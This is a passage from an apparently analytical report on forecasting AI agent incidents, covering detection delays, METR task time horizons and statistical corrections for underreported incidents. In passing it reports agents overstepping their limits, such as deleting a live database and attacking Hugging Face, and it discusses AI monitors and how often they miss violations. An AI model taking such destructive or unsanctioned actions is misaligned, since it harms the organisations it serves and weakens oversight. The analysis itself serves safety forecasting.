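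The final study was the most carefully controlled. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the agent's ordinary record for four and an improved display for the other four. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the improved display, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Most errors came from accepting wrong answers, which participants did for 11 of 24 with each display. They were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted when using the improved display, which raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

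Participants took almost four minutes per answer and knew they were meant to look for mistakes. Several told the researchers they would make less effort in everyday use. But the mistakes were subtle, and the participants hadn't chosen the tasks. The results are a reasonable guide to silent errors, but they give little evidence of whether someone would notice a missing database.

An imperfect reviewer lengthens the detection delay. Suppose a company reviews an agent's work at regular intervals, an error is equally likely to start at any time, and each review has the same chance of catching it. Then:

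average delay = time between reviews × (1 ÷ chance of catching the error − ½)

With weekly reviews, a perfect reviewer would take an average of 3.5 days to catch an error. A reviewer who catches 13 errors out of 24, as in the final study, would take an average of 9.4 days. The true figure would probably be higher, since someone who missed an error because the agent's approach looked reasonable is likely to miss it again. If people review each piece of work only once, they may never find the errors they missed.

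Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users who face repeated approval requests stop reading them closely. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and those who only watch a system gradually lose track of what it is doing. The longer an agent works without trouble, the less prepared its supervisor may be when something goes wrong.

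The argument is plausible, but it draws heavily on research into other kinds of automation and on developers' own accounts. Anthropic's data on Claude Code fit it only partly. Experienced users approve fewer actions individually, as Mitchell and colleagues would expect, but they interrupt the agent more often than beginners. Nobody has measured whether people take longer to notice an agent's errors after months of supervising it, so forecasters have no good basis for assuming that human detection will get faster or slower.

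### When harm takes seconds

Detection can prevent harm only if there is enough time both to notice the problem and to stop the agent:

detection delay + time to stop the agent < time to harm

| Case | Time to harm | Time to detect and stop | Can detection prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database deletion at PocketOS | 9 seconds from the command | About 17 seconds after the step, at the speed of *AIR* | No |
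| Knight Capital passes its $2 million limit | Under a second | 45 minutes | No |
| A refund agent loses $10,000 | 50 hours | Up to 24 hours, with daily checks | Yes, if the check catches it |

Hiring more security staff would not change either "no" in the table. The company has to prevent the action, slow it down, or limit the damage it can do.

Human approval suits actions that are rare, serious and easy to understand, but it becomes expensive at scale. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, 1,000 agents taking 100 actions an hour each would produce 800 approval requests an hour. At one minute per request, the company would need more than 13 people working constantly. At four minutes, roughly the time people took to judge an answer in the final study, it would need 53. A company that hires fewer people is likely to get the hurried approvals that Mitchell and colleagues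 describe.

Approval also fails when the person approving a command doesn't know what it will do, as happened at DataTalks.Club. Grigorev would have learned from a useful approval request that the command would delete a live database and its backups.

Delaying an action instead lengthens the time to harm. The 48-hour hold that PocketOS's hosting provider now puts on deletions is easily long enough when a missing database takes a website down. It helps less if nobody is using the data. If a company discovers such deletions only through a weekly review, and they are equally likely at any time in the week, the hold would save the data in two cases out of seven, or 29%.

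The same method can work for payments and non-urgent emails. It can't help once an agent has read a password or published private data, since there is nothing left to hold back. For those actions, the company has to restrict the agent's access in advance.

Automatic limits are best for errors that grow by repetition. They don't prevent the error, but they put a ceiling on the loss:

largest loss = daily limit × days until detection

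A refund agent that wrongly pays out $200 an hour loses $4,800 a day, or $67,200 if nobody notices for 14 days. A limit of $500 a day would reduce the 14-day loss to $7,000. Ten agents with the same fault and separate limits could still lose $70,000, so the limit should apply to the account they all use.

A limit will sometimes block legitimate work, such as refunds after a product recall, but it also gives staff a reason to check for errors. The refund agent would reach the $500 limit after two and a half hours on the first day. If that triggers an alert that somebody reads, an error that might have gone unnoticed for weeks is discovered the same day.

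## What task time horizons add to the forecast

The speeds and delays in the incident records come from agents used in 2025 and 2026, so a forecast for later years has to allow for how agents are changing. The best-known measure of that change is METR's task time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the tasks that an agent completes half the time. By November 2026, the leading models had a horizon of about a working week, and it has been doubling every few months. It is much less clear whether a longer horizon means that organisations will notice agents' errors later.

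### How METR measures it

METR times people it hires to attempt each task as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, and the longest take people up to 30 hours.

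Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, using the logarithm of the human time. The curve gives a chance of success for a task of any length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

When the task is as long as the horizon, the fraction in the formula is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The slope sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

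For example, METR estimated in a March 2026 analysis that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and the figures in that analysis imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A slope of 0.6 fits both horizons. With that slope, the model should succeed at 82% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 40-hour tasks.

The horizon falls from 12 hours at a 50% chance of success to 70 minutes at 80%, which matters for forecasting accidents because they are much rarer than one task in five. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the curve fits short tasks badly. Agents occasionally fail at even trivial tasks. The 20-second figure is therefore not a usable estimate, but it shows how little a company can learn from a 50% horizon about errors that occur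 once in 100 tasks, let alone once in 100,000 actions.

### From minutes to a working week

METR has published three main estimates of how fast the horizon is growing. The yearly growth in the table is 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months.

| Published | Basis | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
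| January 2026 | Models since 2023, with a larger set of tasks | 4.3 months | 7 times |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the steady acceleration the table seems to show comes from the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the January estimate, compares the old and new suites over the same years. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones, although most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for the later GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

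The January estimate of the doubling time has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, or growth of between 4.8 and 10.6 times a year. The November figure of about 110 days is within that range. The January data gave a doubling time of 89 days, or growth of 17 times a year, when METR used only models released since 2024. Growth since 2023 looks faster than the seven-month trend, but the difference between January's 4.3 months and November's 3.6 is too small to count as evidence of a further speed-up.

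The November estimate comes from METR's latest capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. The human times for the new suite are mostly estimates, as they were for long tasks in the January suite, where METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's March analysis found that only 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

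Press accounts put the newest time horizon estimates at a working week, without giving an uncertainty interval. The January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If the newest estimates are proportionally as uncertain, a reported horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 21 to 91 hours.

### How well the trend holds up

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

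At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by a little over four months. That is acceptable for a rough forecast of when agents will handle month-long tasks, as long as the error is the same for short and long tasks. It might not be, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, as ErnestScribbler points out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured growth.

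METR's own checks mostly lower the recent estimates. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes also cut its horizon, from 12 hours to nine, even though this improved its record. The few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve and so lengthening the estimate.

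In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) asked whether human time is an even scale of difficulty. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models with item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and pupil ability from the same answers. They also replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

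Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted held-out results better than the standard curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from older models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their results matter more for the future, because the relation may not stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest in their data. If it flattens again, the horizon could jump from one week to several with little change in what agents can do.

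Even perfect measurements of past time horizons would not determine future ones. In Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), four reasonable trend models fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, a year of growth at the three published rates gives horizons of about 130, 280 and 400 hours. A forecast should probably try all three rates.

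### What a 40-hour horizon means

The 40 hours in a 40-hour horizon measure how difficult the task is for a person. METR rejects the reading, which is common, that the agent can run by itself for 40 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer actions. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. METR doesn't publish agents' running times because they vary a great deal with the company supplying the model and the software around it.

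An agent can run for weeks with a very short time horizon. METR treats 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems are independent. An agent that approves refunds day and night repeats a short task, so its errors can build up even if its horizon doesn't get longer.

The time horizon also does not measure actions per second or time to harm. A model with a four-minute horizon could have deleted PocketOS's database just as fast.

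The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on any one of them may be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across models. When a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A company that gives the same unsuitable task to 100 copies of an agent should therefore expect closer to 100 failures than 50, possibly all at once.

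### Why longer tasks might delay detection

The most direct way longer time horizons delay detection is that people will delegate longer tasks and wait for the result. Suppose an agent works at five times human speed, an error is equally likely to begin at any point in the run, and the user looks only at the end. The average wait before anyone could notice the error is half the run, which is 12 minutes for a task that takes a person two hours and four hours for one that takes a person 40 hours.

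Some evidence suggests that people are delegating more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how the company's researchers work, reports that agents are handling increasingly complex tasks and that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the median run in Claude Code stayed at around 45 seconds over months when time horizons were growing quickly, so most use apparently doesn't come near the limit of what agents can do. To establish a link between time horizons and delegation, researchers would have to track the same users over time, recording how long the tasks they delegate would take a person and how long they leave the agent alone.

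People may also check less often because they have more agents to check. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents do about three days' work for each day its human researchers work. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve, but running time is the more useful quantity for oversight. A researcher who only watched agents could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of agent activity, and researchers with other work to do have less time than that.

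That ratio gives only an upper limit on attention. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, explains that measuring how people divide their time when an AI assists them would take much richer data, such as logs from coding software or screen recordings. The same recordings would show how often people read what an agent has done. Without them, researchers cannot tell whether users check less because the models are better, because they have grown used to the tool, or because they are busy.

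A longer task should also involve more actions, and so more chances for something to go wrong. If every action carries the same risk, one eight-hour run is no more dangerous than 40 runs of 12 minutes, so a forecaster who already counts exposure in actions would double-count the risk by adding an increase for longer tasks. Longer tasks would add further risk only if errors became more likely late in a run, for example because the agent had lost track of its instructions. To test this, a forecaster would need to know how many actions tasks of different lengths involve and when in a run each error occurred, but METR publishes neither.

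The best-supported concern is that longer work is harder to review. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the decisive mistake typically came long before the visible failure. If that gap grew in proportion to run length, it would exceed five hours in an eight-hour run. METR has also found that agents' work looks considerably worse when someone judges it as a whole instead of running automatic tests, so a user who relies on such tests will accept some faulty work.

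Neither finding shows that task length itself makes errors harder to spot. An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply by planting the same kinds of error in agents' work on one-hour, eight-hour and 40-hour tasks, then measuring how many of the errors reviewers catch and how long reviewers take to find them.

### Why better agents might narrow the gap

More capable agents should fail less often at any given task, but people may respond by giving them longer tasks. In METR's formula, if the slope is fixed, the chance of success depends only on the task's length relative to the horizon, so the failure rate stays the same if tasks lengthen in proportion to the horizon. The next table compares horizons of 12 and 40 hours, with a slope of 0.6 and an agent working at five times human speed. Using the same slope for both is reasonable because METR found that a single slope for all models predicted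 unseen results best.

| | 12-hour horizon, 1-hour tasks | 40-hour horizon, 1-hour tasks | 40-hour horizon, 3.3-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a task fails | 18% | 10% | 18% |
| Failures per 1,000 human hours of work | 184 | 99 | 55 |
| Average wait until the end of the run | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 20 minutes |

If people keep delegating the same tasks, failures fall by almost half and people notice them just as quickly. If people lengthen the tasks in proportion to the horizon, far fewer failures occur, but each one goes unnoticed for longer. These two effects cancel, so the average number of unnoticed failures at any moment is the same as with the 12-hour horizon. That number rises only if people delegate more work in total, check less thoroughly, or lengthen their tasks faster than the horizon grows.

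The total amount of work is therefore crucial. OpenAI reports that its researchers' use of agents is growing rapidly, and a tenfold increase in work would outweigh the improvement in either of the last two columns.

A failed task is usually not an incident, though, because most failures produce a wrong answer or broken code that harms nobody. An agent can also cause an incident while completing its task. METR checks its test runs for cheating and changes the scores where necessary, so the horizon reflects whether an agent really solved the task, but it doesn't count the rules the agent broke. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed considerable skill to do so. More capable agents may therefore cause fewer accidents through incompetence and more serious ones when they pursue a goal in a way nobody wanted.

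Better models could also do the monitoring. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, the long computations that produce new models, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Agents may therefore become useful monitors before they can reliably do the work they monitor.

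Watching a computation for signs of trouble is easier than deciding whether another agent has gone too far. A failure rate of 21% is high for a safeguard. A second monitor would cut that rate to about 4% if the two failed independently. But a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, so a second copy of the same model might help little. Companies would probably gain more by using a different model, or a fixed rule, as the second check.

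### Weaker performance on judgement and real work

Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on judgement-based tasks to remain difficult to establish.

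This weakness affects both agents and the AI monitors that watch them. An agent that finds an access token in an unrelated file may have the technical skill to use it but lack the judgement to know whether the owner would want that. A monitor also needs judgement to recognise that another agent has exceeded its instructions. If technical skill keeps growing faster than judgement, agents will be able to do more that nobody intended, and AI monitors will be best at catching the clearest violations.

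Agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, which would put the 50% horizon for that kind of work at around two to four hours. Faisal describes a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real work at nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates from METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

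Users who notice this difference will presumably keep checking long tasks, which would limit detection delays, but those who believe the headline figure may hand over a week's work and stop checking on it. We can't tell from METR's measurements which response is more common.

### Separating the horizon from the calendar

It is hard to tell from comparing detection delays with agents' time horizons whether longer horizons lengthen the delays, because horizons have risen almost in step with release dates. If delays are longer in 2027 than in 2025, the cause could be longer tasks, more agents per person, new kinds of users or a change in which incidents become public. All of these would correlate with the horizon even if it had no effect on delays.

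A better test would compare organisations that used different models for similar work at the same time. In August 2025, companies could choose between GPT-5, with an estimated horizon of 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480), and Claude Opus 4, with 101 minutes (58 to 170). Even that comparison would be weak, because the intervals overlap. It would also require incident records to name the exact model, so the coding sheet needs a field for it. Until such a study is done, a forecast should use the horizon mainly to vary how much work people give to agents, and treat longer detection delays as a separate scenario.

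## Correcting for missing and late-reported incidents

Public reports of agent incidents can increase because agents go wrong more often, because people use them more, or because more of the incidents become public. The number of reports is the product of all three:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × probability that an incident is reported

Suppose reports triple while agent use grows fivefold. If the probability of reporting an incident stays the same, the incident rate per unit of use has fallen by 40%. But if companies have become half as likely to report an incident, the rate has risen by 20%. A forecaster therefore needs evidence about agent use and the probability of reporting, as well as a count of reports.

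### Measuring how much people use agents

Nobody publishes industry-wide totals for agent runs, actions or hours worked. Developers can count these for their own products, but they mostly publish users, messages and revenue. A useful total would also have to be broken down by type of access. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, so the rate of deletions should be calculated per run in which an agent has permission to delete something. Anthropic's sample of almost a million customer actions shows what share appeared irreversible, but not how many such actions its customers' agents take in a year.

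Researchers estimate AI use from indirect measures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, combines several of them into an index.

| Substitute | Weakness as a measure of agent use |
|---|---|
| Weekly or monthly users | Someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who runs agents all day; almost all business use is missing |
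| Daily messages | One message can start a single action or thousands |
| Tokens (the pieces of text that models process) | Reasoning models use far more tokens for small gains; Google's total includes AI in ordinary searches |
| Business spending on access to models | Models that companies run themselves are missing; falling prices hide growth in use |

Spending and tokens are probably the best of these for agents, because long agent runs use a lot of both. But neither shows what the agents were allowed to do.

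Between 2023 and 2025, the index of use grew about 19-fold. A matching index of incidents, made up of public reports, lawsuits and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, grew less than fourfold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. When Trout and colleagues left out one source at a time, the drop ranged from 69% to 89%.

This ratio is the incident rate multiplied by the probability of reporting, so it could have fallen without AI becoming safer. If people had gone from reporting 10% of incidents to reporting 2%, the ratio would have fallen by 80% with no change in the incident rate. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing as AI failures become too routine to attract coverage. Their only comparison within a single company found a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT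 messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by 12%. Those figures mostly concern misuse by people, so they are weak evidence about accidents caused by agents.

### Incidents that nobody has found yet

Even with perfect exposure data, right truncation would leave out recent incidents that nobody has detected yet. It distorts detection delays even more than it distorts incident counts.

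Suppose ten incidents begin at the start of each month for a year, and people find five of each month's incidents after one month and the other five after twelve. By the end of the year, they have found all 60 of the quick ones but only the five slow ones from January. The mean delay for these 65 incidents is (60 × 1 + 5 × 12) ÷ 65 = 1.85 months, while the true mean for all 120 is 6.5 months.

The error is worse when the number of incidents is growing, because a larger share of them are recent. The right-hand column of the table assumes 10 incidents in January, 20 in February and so on up to 120 in December. The last two rows assume that all of the slow incidents and none of the quick ones do serious harm before detection.

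| | Ten every month | Ten more each month |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents begun | 120 | 780 |
| Known at the end of the year | 65 | 395 |
| Mean delay among known incidents | 1.85 months | 1.14 months |
| True mean delay | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Late-detection share among known incidents | 8% | 1% |
| True late-detection share | 50% | 50% |

Truncation can also create a trend where there is none. If the incidents are grouped by the month they began, January's have a mean delay of 6.5 months and all the later ones have a delay of one month. An analyst who didn't allow for truncation would conclude that detection became more than six times faster in February.

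Collecting data for longer solves the problem only if the number of incidents per month is stable. In that case, the discoveries in any later month consist of five quick incidents from the month before and five slow ones from a year before, and their average delay is the true mean of 6.5 months. If monthly incidents grew tenfold between those two starting dates, there would be 50 quick discoveries for every five slow ones, and the average would be two months. As long as agent use is growing fast, a simple average of known delays will be too short every year.

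The easiest correction is to use only incidents from periods old enough for every incident to have been reported. Here only January qualifies, and its ten incidents give the right answer. This method requires knowing the longest possible delay, and it discards data on the newest agents, which forecasters most want to learn about.

A better method works backwards from the longest delay and compares incidents only with others that had as long to surface. January's incidents are the only ones that began twelve months ago, and five of the ten took the full twelve months. No incident from any month took between two and eleven, so the remaining half must have taken one. Growth doesn't bias this method. The resulting delays can also correct the count:

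estimated incidents = incidents found so far ÷ share normally found in the time elapsed

For each month from February to December, that is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10, which brings the total back to 120.

The correction is fragile, though, because it depends entirely on January. If six of January's ten incidents had been slow instead of five, the estimated total would be about 148. The correction also assumes that detection works the same way all year. If a new monitor had caught every incident within a month from July onwards, the method would wrongly double the counts for the second half of the year and give a total of 180. The method also can't reveal delays longer than the period covered. Analysts sometimes extend the range by fitting a curve, such as a log-normal, but the data can't confirm the part of the curve beyond the longest observable delay.

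The Kaplan–Meier estimator, many analysts' first choice for waiting times, doesn't work for detection times. It is designed for cases that are in the data but haven't ended, and nobody has a list of undetected incidents. It is suitable for containment times, because the dataset includes incidents that people have detected but not yet stopped.

### Nowcasting late reports

A company may detect an incident long before it becomes public. The OECD's entry for PocketOS is dated three days after the deletion, and other companies may wait months. A public dataset therefore misses recent incidents that have not been detected, as well as those that have been detected but are not yet public. Correcting for slow publication does not show how quickly companies detect incidents, so the forecaster needs to estimate the two delays separately. For this reason, the coding sheet records both the detection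 time and the publication date.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent cases of a disease, and they use a method called nowcasting to estimate how many have already occurred. They divide the number of cases reported so far by the share usually reported by this point. If a database usually receives reports of 40% of incidents within a month, four reports for last month suggest ten incidents.

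*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) applies this to the AI Incident Database, using data collected in October 2025, when the database had 1,200 incidents. Its model uses incident reports, a measure of exposure, past reporting delays and Google search interest. The model corrects recent counts for delay, adjusts them for exposure and, where needed, for media attention, then assigns each period to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion".

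Abraham and colleagues tried this correction on incidents involving driverless cars and deepfakes (AI-generated fake images, video or audio of real people). For the 75 driverless-car incidents, the average reporting delay was 170 days. A log-normal curve fitted the delays better than two alternatives and implies a median of 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the average. The researchers corrected only the last six months, because 95% of the delays they observed were shorter than that. But their fitted curve implies that about 18% of reports arrive more than six months after the incident, so counts for older months would also be incomplete.

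Deepfake reports seem to arrive much faster. Since 2021, the median delay has been one day, and 97.7% of incidents have been reported within four months. The true delays are probably longer, because these figures are themselves right-truncated and include only incidents that have already been reported. The database's editors also use the publication date when they can't date the event, which makes the delay look close to zero. Abraham and colleagues limited the correction to a factor of five. It also leaves months with no known incidents at zero, and 57% of the months in the driverless-car data had none.

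Driverless cars are an unusually good test case because California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days. Monthly counts from the two sources were barely related, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting never raised the correlation above 0.20. The phases derived from the two sources matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

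The clearest failure came in October 2023, when the driverless-car company Cruise suspended operations. Collisions in Cruise's official reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but measured risk in the AI Incident Database rose because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

The main problem was therefore missing reports rather than late ones. Nowcasting corrects for incidents that will eventually reach the database, but most of the collisions never did. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide which phase a type of incident is in, using the model as one input. They show that someone reading the driverless-car entries could identify the arrival of Waymo and the arrival and departure of Cruise. This is encouraging, but Abraham and colleagues already knew the industry's history.

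There is no official count of deepfake incidents to compare with the model's estimates. The model estimates that a lasting increase in risk began in March 2022, about a year before raw reports surged, and this result held when most of the model's settings were changed. The result depends on measuring exposure by the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Between February and September 2025, incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, but risk adjusted for exposure fell back to about its long-run average because the projects had become more popular. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had really become less risky for a given amount of use.

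Correcting the counts also didn't make the future trend clear. Three forecasting models using the same corrected deepfake data predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) relies less on incident databases. The analyst starts with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using official data if possible, combinations of partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. Incident databases usually give only a lower bound on the harm. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

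The problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per unit falls, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per unit rises. The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means the true figure probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A simulation then draws many possible values and calculates how much support each category has.

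| Case | Harm | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes in the US, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 | 57 million to 187 million miles | 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles | Mitigating (91%) |
| Chatbots failing to discourage self-harm, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 million to 4 million conversations | 4 million to 12 million conversations | 60% to 33% | Mitigating (59%) |
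| Breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, 2024 to 2025 | 117 to 50 recorded | Unknown | Unknown | Unclassifiable |

The driverless-car result is convincing. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation from Waymo's figures, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry. With either estimate alone, the crash rate is between 4.4 and 7.5 per million miles, still lower than in 2024.

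The chatbot result is weaker than it looks because the improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's published rates of undesired responses, which fell from about 60% to 8% by late 2025, and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved equally. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying their exposure estimate by these rates, so errors in the number of conversations mostly cancel out.

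The financial case shows why attacks are harder to assess than accidents. Recorded breaches fell by more than half at large firms but rose by 40% across the sector. Most failed attacks go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify the trend.

The approach would suit agents well if the data existed. A forecaster might take all runs in which a coding agent could delete a live database and ask how many ended in an unwanted deletion in 2026 and in 2027. Public records would provide a minimum number of deletions. But with no published count of such runs, estimates of exposure could easily differ by more than a factor of 100, and the result today would probably be "unclassifiable".

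Missing incidents distort a comparison between two periods only when the share of incidents that databases capture changes. If databases capture 2% of incidents in both years, the trend is correct even though the totals are far too low.

### Why the captured share changes

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident has to pass six stages before it appears in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and disclose it, and then the database's editors must find the report and decide that it is in scope. If the share of incidents passing each stage rose from 70% to 80%, the share reaching the database would rise from 12% to 26%, and reports would more than double without any change in what agents did.

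Media attention affects several of these stages. In Abraham and colleagues' deepfake data, a large rise in searches for the word "deepfake" was associated with 88% more incidents after adjusting for exposure and time, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Adjusting for attention can remove a real increase, because people search for a problem more when it is getting worse. A forecaster should show results with and without this adjustment.

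Incident databases based on media coverage also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers incidents involving children, notes that slow harms seldom produce an event that anyone can report. Silent agent errors are under-represented for the same reason.

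One prolific source can greatly affect the measured share of incidents that involve real harm. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a single website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Removing them raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, so agents would appear to have become more dangerous if that site stopped publishing.

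Duplicates inflate incident counts. The OECD's monitor groups news stories within a four-day window, so it can count a follow-up article published a week later as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends. The AI Incident Database undercounts when one entry covers several cases, as incident 1201 does. The coding sheet's rule of one row per chain of events fixes both problems, but someone has to read the entries to apply it.

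The definition of an incident can also change. New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, before legislators adopted California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Company figures can jump for similar reasons. In 2024, OpenAI dropped a conversation-sharing feature and removed the links in bulk, which accounted for over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals. When a definition changes, analysts should recode the old records under the new rule, or code at least one year under both.

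Better monitoring is the change that matters most for forecasting detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company with gaps like that will find more incidents when it improves its monitors. If it has 100 incidents a year and goes from detecting 40 to 80, its count doubles even though its agents are no worse. OpenAI's extension of monitoring to research runs after the Hugging Face breach could easily have this effect. A company can distinguish better detection from worse agent behavior by saving a random sample of agent transcripts from each period and running the same monitor on all of them.

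### Using overlap to estimate what is missing

When two databases record incidents independently, their overlap indicates how many incidents both have missed. If the second database contains a third of the incidents in the first, it has probably found about a third of all incidents. This method is called capture–recapture, after ecologists who mark animals, release them and see how many turn up in the next catch:

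estimated total = incidents in A × incidents in B ÷ incidents in both

Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched titles for "agent" and found 20 entries in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with six incidents in both. Applied to these counts, the formula gives an estimated total of 53 incidents, or 50 after a standard correction for small samples. The searches found 30 different incidents, so about 20 would be missing from both databases.

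That estimate isn't reliable, because the databases are not independent. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database probably draw on substantially overlapping news sources, and AIAAIC also depends largely on press coverage. Suppose there are 200 incidents, of which journalists report 100, and each database independently records half of the reported ones. Each database then contains 50 incidents, with 25 in common, so the formula gives a total of 100, which leaves out the 100 incidents that journalists didn't report.

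Failing to match reports of the same incident has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. If two of the six shared incidents had not been matched because their titles differed, the corrected estimate would have been 70 instead of 50.

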